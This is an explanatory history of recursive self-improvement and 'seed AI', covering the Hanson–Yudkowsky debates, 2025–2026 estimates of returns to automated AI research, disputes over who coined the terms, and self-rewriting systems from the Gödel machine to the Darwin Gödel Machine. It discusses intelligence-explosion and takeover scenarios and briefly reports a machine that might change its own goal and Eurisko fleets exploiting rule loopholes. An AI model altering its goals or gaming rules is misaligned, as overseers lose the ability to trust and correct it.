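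The equation allows many kinds of growth, depending on P. Here are three examples that all start at y = 1:

| Rule | Kind of growth | y at time 0.5 | y at time 0.9 | y at time 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y′ = 1 | Constant | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| y′ = y | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| y′ = y² | Infinite in finite time | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Like the research community in Solomonoff's equations, y in the last row becomes infinite at a definite time, which here is time 1.

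Yudkowsky warned against taking the equation literally and said he would bet "all my worldly possessions" that the AI would not follow it. He used it to show what was wrong with comparing a seed AI to evolution or economic growth. He said his forecast came from working out how the seed AI itself would behave.

Later that month, Yudkowsky relied more on equations. In *AI big wins* (1998), he claimed that for any reasonable function f, the equation y′ = f(y) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". This is wrong. If y′ = √y, for example, y grows roughly with the square of time, so it takes longer and longer to double but never levels off.

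In the same message he suggested t′ = eᵗ as a model of technology that also raises intelligence. Under this equation, progress becomes infinite at a definite date. Hanson replied on 24 September that with different constants even this equation could take centuries to produce much growth. For instance, if t′ = 0.01e^(0.2t), with time in years and t starting at 0, t becomes infinite after 500 years. That evening Yudkowsky agreed that the model was "just as worthless" as an argument from Moore's law on one of his web pages, which he had already renounced. Hanson's summary of that argument matches the doubling series in "Staring into the Singularity", so some version of the series existed by September 1998.

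Hanson also asked Yudkowsky why he expected each extra unit of intelligence to add more to the rate of improvement than the last one did. If it does, growth is faster than exponential, though it may still be very slow for a long time. If it adds less, growth is slower than exponential.

On 25 September Yudkowsky gave two answers that didn't depend on a formula. One was that an AI can't use the same trick twice, just as a program can't compress all of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, into a single byte. A small improvement therefore tends not to lead to others, but a large one may free enough computing power for the AI to redesign itself, and so lead to another large improvement.

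The other answer was that computers and brains work at such different speeds that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the AI improved at a pace that looked steady to people. He expected a given version either to do everything it could within hours or to get bogged down for centuries. He allowed one exception, which has turned out to be important. If people had to do part of the work, they might hold the AI to their own pace.

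### Small insights and easy wins

Hanson thought the best evidence about growing intelligence was the growth that had already happened. On 8 September he argued that people know and can do vastly more than their ancestors of 100,000 years ago, and he drew lessons from that growth. He said people make the easy improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter, and the whole world economy improves together, so no single creature improves itself alone. In his view, large, easy improvements are very rare, and most growth comes from accumulating small ones.

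Yudkowsky saw the history of AI as a few big wins in a wasteland of failures. Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that if half a dozen big insights had produced most of the progress, somebody could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. That is very far from true. Hanson added that Yudkowsky counted Eurisko as a big win but ignored the lesson that had led Lenat to Cyc, that researchers had found most of the big wins and now had to collect many small pieces of knowledge.

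Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was wrong, because Cyc had failed at all its major goals. He summed up each of his big wins in a sentence or two. He also summed up general relativity in two sentences, and said they take years to understand. But this example supports Hanson at least as much as Yudkowsky, since the sentences are useless to anyone who hasn't learned the physics behind them. Yudkowsky himself said that this physics contains many small insights.

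Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what history shows. Yudkowsky pointed to writing, the printing press and the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans whose rise he considered very sharp. Hanson answered that such breakthroughs changed growth rates but did not cause sudden jumps in level, since the number of Cro-Magnons didn't increase a hundredfold in a few years. He accepted that growth rates might rise again, but thought this was far from supporting "AI gods in a few weeks".

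Hanson then listed about a dozen kinds of growth, including scientific progress, the growth of cities and the experience of learning programs, and asked which Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. "None, of course", Yudkowsky answered on 17 September. He said that arguments by analogy for the Singularity were as worthless as those against it, which meant giving up the analogy with the Cro-Magnons too.

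A week later, Hanson imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10% better. As the AI improves, it can test and carry out ideas faster. But it tries the most promising ones first, so it has to go through more and more ideas to find one that works, and each takes more effort. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should improve faster than the problems get harder.

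Yudkowsky welcomed this as the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. He agreed that progress at any one level of intelligence would come in a spurt and then tail off, as it had for AM and Eurisko. Human science avoids this, he argued, because it includes all sorts of people, and a genius eventually appears. He compared an AI to a physics profession in which everyone is a Newton until everyone becomes an Einstein.

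Yudkowsky cared about whether one spurt could carry the AI to the next level, where it would have a new list of ideas. He compared the AI to a climber whose arms get longer at each rung of a ladder. The climber either goes all the way up or gets stuck at a rung where it can't reach the next one until a human gives it a boost.

On 28 September Hanson complained that they were "going in circles". He wrote that people also add to their lists and reorder them as they learn, and that this had rarely produced growth faster than exponential. He was right that Yudkowsky had explained how r could be more than 1 without giving much reason to think it would be. But people's brains had stayed much the same throughout Hanson's examples of human progress, so those examples couldn't show that r would be less than 1 for a program that redesigned itself.

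### The argument resumes in 2008

Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

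Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

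Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop had been too weak. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky 2008) compares self-improvement to buying bonds. Somebody who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Their income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. For it to grow exponentially, they have to keep reinvesting the payments. In this analogy, a compiler that compiles itself is like a single bond, while the improvements made by Engelbart and Eurisko yielded too little to produce many more.

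He also compared chip engineers who use computers with engineers who run on them. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future might cut the time needed to double chip performance from 18 months to 17. But if the engineers were themselves software, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. He said this wasn't a realistic forecast and left out the interesting case of minds that get smarter as well as faster.

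Hanson commented that factors that reinforce one another don't always produce accelerating growth, and that the model left out things that even the simplest economic models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving AIs wouldn't take off. He added that if the returns were poor enough, an AI improving itself this way would progress more slowly than if its rate of work had stayed fixed. This was a considerable retreat from his claim that the curve must be flat or sharp.

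In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated the size of the returns as an open question. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The crucial number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, which plays the same part as r. At k = 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a few neutrons appeared after a delay. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of an explosion therefore depends on both k and how long each round takes.

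Yudkowsky then described three positions:

- **Fizzle, k below 1.** Extra thinking brings only logarithmic returns. With logarithms to base 10, a million units of work yields 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 6 raises the result to about 6.000003.
- **Combustion, k slightly above 1.** AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, and no single AI matters much. He attributed this view roughly to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it.
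- **Explosion, k well above 1.** One AI rewrites its software or acquires much more hardware, and quickly leaves everyone behind.

To support the third, he argued that evolution hadn't needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to get exponentially harder to find. He admitted that this was incredibly oversimplified. He had refused to consider this sort of evidence in 1998, although he was now using it for the narrower question of how hard it is to improve a brain. He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns precisely enough for historical evidence to contradict them.

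### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 AI companies were using AI in their own research, so people could start using data to estimate the returns to research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that rapid, sustained progress without more hardware requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the performance of the software, over many doublings. It puts the chance of this at roughly even. It also mentions a feedback loop that failed, in which the Xerox 914 photocopier technically helped people develop better photocopiers but the effect died out almost at once.

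*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states the condition more generally, using two numbers. The first is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithms raises an AI's capabilities, and the second is the percentage by which a 1% rise in capabilities speeds up the search for better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of these numbers, plus any direct effect of existing algorithms on that search, is more than 1.

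This total is closely related to r, but gains die out when r is below 1, whereas progress can continue indefinitely when the total is somewhat below 1. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, as in the equation y′ = √y, where the total is 0.5. An estimate just below 1 would therefore be evidence against a sudden rise but would not imply a stall.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) assumes that AI has taken over all AI research, and uses figures equivalent to a total of 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the last, compared with 50% in Yudkowsky's 1996 series. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as it did originally after about 17 months.

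Other estimates show how uncertain such figures are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) from how much it gets done per unit of computing on those tasks (efficiency). The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both above 1. But the 95% intervals run from 0.60 to 8.22 and from 0.45 to 2.52, so either acceleration or a slowdown is possible. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, which makes it the likelier bottleneck. In 1998 Yudkowsky had expected roughly the opposite, that an AI would find it easy to optimise its code and hard to give itself new abilities.

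*how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates a roughly 60% chance that progress will keep accelerating after an initial jump from automating research. According to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, all such work has relied on flawed data and models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds a condition that More would have recognised. Even if better AI outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas, an explosion also requires that extra thinking can substitute for the computing power used in experiments.

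The most direct measurement comes from a November 2026 report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

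This is good evidence that the loop exists, but we can't work out r from one increase in speed. We would also need to know how much the AI produced by the faster research speeds up the next round. If the speed has gone from 1 to 2, a rise to 2.5 in the next comparable round would suggest an r of 0.5, and a rise to 3.2 would suggest an r of 1.2.

Studies of smaller systems don't settle the question either. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed programs that revise themselves and found that some can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The studies don't yet show that this improvement reliably accelerates. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reported preliminary evidence from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended research on their own, though it acknowledged that speeding up AI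 research might not require that ability.

So far the pattern fits Hanson's expectations fairly well, since progress has sped up and many people and AIs share the work. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 says that AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Yudkowsky had allowed for steady progress as long as people did part of the work, so this evidence doesn't test his forecast for an AI that improves itself alone.

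## Who has been credited with the idea since 1999

When Yudkowsky wrote in November 1999 that he had invented the term "seed AI", he was correcting Harris about what it meant. He didn't claim to be the first to think of a self-improving machine. Some later writers credit him with both the idea and the name, and others don't mention him.

### The history of the two terms

Harris came across the term on a philosophy list in about March 1999, six months after Yudkowsky used it in announcing "Coding a Transhuman AI", so the thread may have been about that page. Only a use from before September 1998 would refute the claim, and nobody seems to have produced one.

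By June 1999 other people already associated Yudkowsky with the concept of seed AI as well as the name, and he was replying to messages headed "Eliezer's Seed AI concept". But he used somebody else's program, Eurisko, to explain it. When O'Regan objected that optimising code to get better at optimising code sounded circular and empty, Yudkowsky replied that Eurisko's heuristics had improved one another without circularity because Eurisko was also improving them for all sorts of other problems.

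The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Yudkowsky wrote about "self-enhancement" in 1998. In February 2002 he posted an extract that used both "self-improvement" and "recursively self-enhancing intelligence", and the draft chapter he circulated that April used "recursive self-improvement". It is hard to credit the phrase to one person with much confidence. "Self-improvement" was on the agenda at Dartmouth in 1956, and programmers use the word "recursive" every day, so somebody may well have combined them earlier.

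Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traced both terms to that chapter, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". He dated it to 2007, when it finally appeared in a book, which is five years too late for "recursive self-improvement" and nine years too late for "seed AI". He also found that most terms coined by writers on this subject are never used again, and that "recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that caught on. In his chronology, "seed AI" appears only beside Yudkowsky's chapter, although the philosopher Nick Bostrom also used it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom presented seed AI as a variation on Turing's child machine and credited Yudkowsky with the term.

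As the longer phrase spread, its meaning changed. Cunningham quotes a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who used it for an AI that could design and develop its own successor without human help. This is closer to Good's series of machines than to a program editing itself. Clark then distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies become more and more productive and no program has to understand itself.

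According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the same month, OpenAI said after Anthropic's report that it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in existing systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory named after the idea. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) In July, Chen and colleagues gave their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* a subtitle that extends the term from "bounded self-refinement" to "autonomous research loops".

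### The dispute on LessWrong

Some years after the 1999 exchange, readers of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, argued about whether the idea was his. Someone had listed it among his ideas. Another reader asked when he had come up with it, because it also appeared in *Ventus*, a science-fiction novel by Karl Schroeder published in 2000.

In the novel, people build a machine that can build a machine smarter than itself. That machine builds another, and before long the machines are making things their original designers don't recognise. The book also has AIs called the Winds, which grow from seeds that researchers sent into deep space and develop in ways nobody expected.

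*Ventus* was published in 2000, so it can't be the source of a page that was online in September 1998. Schroeder presumably wrote the novel earlier, but there is no sign that Yudkowsky saw the manuscript. The novel is better evidence of how familiar the general idea had become. Schroeder could explain a chain of ever-smarter machines in a few sentences, and could have picked up the idea from Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky or other science fiction.

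One reader saw Good's influence in the passage but little of Yudkowsky's. That seems right, since the machines in it build other machines and none studies its own program. Somebody else insisted that the Winds were seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense. They do start small and develop by themselves, but nothing in the quoted passages indicates that they understand or rewrite their own code, which was the core of his definition.

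The reader who had brought up *Ventus* also quoted Good's 1965 paragraph, a much stronger objection because Good published it 33 years before Yudkowsky's page. The paragraph shows that Yudkowsky didn't originate the idea of an intelligence explosion, but not that Good had thought of a program that starts below human level and works on its own source code.

Part of the argument was about Wikipedia, which had apparently called Yudkowsky the originator of "Seed AI theory". The objector thought this was odd if Yudkowsky had only named the idea. Another participant replied that the phrase probably referred to his detailed writings, which were certainly his own work, and suspected that the article was largely marketing for the Singularity Institute. The objector said the question had been whether Yudkowsky invented the idea itself, not just one version of it.

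### Whom the histories name

In his later work, Yudkowsky gave Good more credit than Good's paper supports. The 2002 chapter hadn't cited Good. But in another chapter, written around 2006, Yudkowsky named recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast, and cited Good's 1965 paper for it. He then described an AI that rewrites its own cognitive functions and so gets better at rewriting them, which Good had not described.

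Other people have made the same substitution. Schmidhuber's 2017 slides summarise Good's paper as remarks on an explosion "through recursive self-improvement", a phrase that first appeared about 37 years after the paper. According to one encyclopedia article on the singularity, an upgradable agent in Good's model goes through successive cycles of self-improvement. The closest Good came to this in 1965 was his reply about a machine that improves itself by acquiring new equipment. Anyone who learns about Good from these summaries will naturally conclude that Yudkowsky had little left to add.

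Accounts from recent research differ a good deal. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave a short history of self-improving AI before presenting a program of their own. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, proposed that people and AI systems should improve each other instead. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) has a brief history of programs that rewrite themselves. The table compares these with some broader accounts:

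| Account | Early work it mentions | Credit to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong's encyclopedia entry | Samuel's work on machine learning and, in at least one version, Lenat | Coining "seed AI" |
| Yampolskiy | Turing, Good, Minsky and von Neumann | Terms for describing how improvements lead to one another |
| Zhang and colleagues | Good and Schmidhuber | A citation about safety |
| Weston and Foerster | Turing, then the Gödel machine | Not named in the text |
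| Cunningham | Good and Vinge | Coining "seed AI" and "recursive self-improvement" |
| *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* | The Gödel machine | Not named in its history |

Some of these differences come from each account's purpose. Cunningham was collecting terms, so he had no reason to include von Neumann or Minsky. Zhang and colleagues were building a program, and needed to cite designs more than forecasts. Still, it is surprising that most of these histories omit Lenat, since Eurisko changed some of its own heuristics. LessWrong's entry does include him.

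The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave Yudkowsky far more credit. In its 2013 book edition of his debate with Hanson, it called him the "foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". He worked there, so the description is better evidence of how the Institute presented him than of his place in the field.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 as the first concept of a fully self-referential problem solver that rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky's definition of seed AI, from November 1999, already described an AI that rewrites both its code and its architecture. Schmidhuber has the better claim to being first if a concept has to be precise enough to prove theorems about.

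### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite bad at its job, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about its environment, and its goal. In the main example, the goal is to maximise expected future reward:

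u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E means the expected value. The machine then works like this:

1. The problem solver gets on with its task while the searcher looks for a possible rewrite and a proof about it.
2. The proof has to show that making the rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the program as it is.
3. If the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace the problem solver, the searcher or both.

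To meet this condition, the machine must prove that making a rewrite now is better than leaving its program alone and continuing to search. Suppose it has 100 hours left and earns one unit of reward an hour. A rewrite that takes two hours to install would then let it earn 1.5 units an hour, for a total of 147 instead of 100. That gain isn't enough to justify the rewrite, because the machine may find something better if it keeps searching. Schmidhuber therefore argued that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its goal.

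The proof must also account for all the later rewrites that this one makes possible, and a single proof covers every level of improvement. In Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, improving the improver required a separate level of search, and improving that level required another.

The rewrites needn't make the machine more intelligent. It might spend ten years of a 100-year life building faster hardware, if it could prove that this would bring more reward. But it might delete its own proof searcher if repeating one simple action forever would bring the most reward. It could also change its goal, if the new one was better by the standards of the old one.

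The main difficulty is finding the proofs. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine cannot make some useful changes. A real machine also could not make any change whose proof took too long to find. Schmidhuber thought these limits shouldn't worry us, because people can't do much either if no proof exists. That defence is unconvincing, because programmers constantly make useful changes that they have tested but never proved useful.

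Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool for running tests, which sounds useful for a program that writes code but may hinder it if the tool was designed for a different setup. Whether the tool helps depends on details of the model and the task that nobody knows how to express as axioms.

In work published between 1994 and 1997, Schmidhuber's group had already built programs that could change their own behaviour, including the way they made changes, and that relied on measurement instead of proof to judge the results. A procedure called the success-story algorithm periodically checked whether reward had come in faster since each change, and undid changes that hadn't led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. These programs were running before Yudkowsky published his 1998 page, though they learned particular tasks and had nothing like the general intelligence he wanted.

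Schmidhuber built the Gödel machine out of his own earlier work and that of Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter on searching through all possible programs, and he almost certainly didn't get it from Yudkowsky. In the 2006 revision, he cited Samuel, Solomonoff and Lenat but neither Good nor Yudkowsky, and wrote that there had been little work on self-improving machines outside his own laboratories. He dismissed Eurisko's method as "human-assisted". Yudkowsky's chapter and an account of the Gödel machine appeared in the same 2007 book, but by then both designs were several years old.

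The Gödel machine has a good claim to be a seed AI under the 1999 definition, at least on paper. It has a complete description of its own code, can work out what a change would do, and can rewrite everything. It fits Yudkowsky's 2002 account less well, because he thought an AI needed some general intelligence before self-improvement would yield anything, whereas Schmidhuber's machine can start with a mediocre problem solver and a search for proofs. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* notes, a workable version wasn't possible until programs based on large language models became powerful enough, and those programs dropped the proofs.

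### Coding agents that edit their own programs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented in May 2025, tests its rewrites instead of proving that they are useful. It consists of many versions of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software. The agent can change the code around the model, including its tools and its instructions for approaching a task, but the model stays the same. In the main experiment, the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

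The process began with one simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round went as follows:

1. The system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studied the records of its own performance on a set of programming problems and proposed an improvement.
3. It made the change to its own code, which produced a new agent.
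4. The system tested the new agent. If it ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents mattered. In the best agent's ancestry, the score fell in rounds 4 and 56, but later descendants scored higher than before the drops. One reason to keep several lines of agents is Minsky's Mesa Phenomenon, in which small changes often don't show which direction a search should take.

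After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent could replace a particular piece of text in a file instead of the whole file. It also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best one. The table shows its scores and those of the best agent from a second run. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python software projects, while Polyglot uses several programming languages.

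| Test | Original agent | Best self-edited agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as during the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, switched to OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent from a separate run on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The improvements also worked with other models and on another set of problems, so they weren't just tricks for one test. This is an advance on Eurisko's fleets, many of which depended on loopholes in the game's rules.

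Zhang and colleagues also ran a kind of comparison missing from Lenat's reports. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never used their new abilities in the next round. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. In the full system progress continued, which is evidence that some improvements helped produce later ones, but not that they came faster and faster.

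The design comes mainly from Schmidhuber, as its name reflects, and from research on how evolution keeps producing new things. Yudkowsky is cited alongside Bostrom and others in a discussion of risk. There may be a more distant connection through Eurisko, which both Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber knew about, but a shared influence doesn't mean that either took the idea from the other.

The Darwin Gödel Machine fits part of Yudkowsky's definition. Its agents read their own code, can roughly identify its purpose, and rewrite it. They can't rewrite the language model, which does most of their reasoning, or the procedure that chooses and keeps agents. Zhang and colleagues left both for future work. On Yudkowsky's 2002 scale for understanding code, the system would probably reach the third level, where an AI connects a simple measure of usefulness with new methods and tests them. It is much further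 from redesigning its intelligence as a whole.

Several other agents relax one or another of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes three of them:

- **Gödel Agent** changes its own code while it is running.
- **The Huxley-Gödel Machine** judges an agent by the branch of descendants it produces. This matters because the agent that solves the most problems may not be the best at producing improved agents.
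- **Live-SWE-Agent** makes new tools for itself in the middle of a task.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that in Gödel Agent and a 2026 system called Hyperagents, the procedure for making changes can itself be changed. McCarthy asked for this in 1958. Eurisko's attempts to modify its control code always caused bugs, but these newer systems have improved their performance in several subjects.

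In December 2025, Weston and Foerster still classed recursive self-improvement as theoretical. Their demanding definition requires a system to be able to change its parameters, training data, objective, architecture and code, and to use this ability to design successively more capable versions of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its code and the organisation of the agent around the model, but not its parameters, training data or objective.
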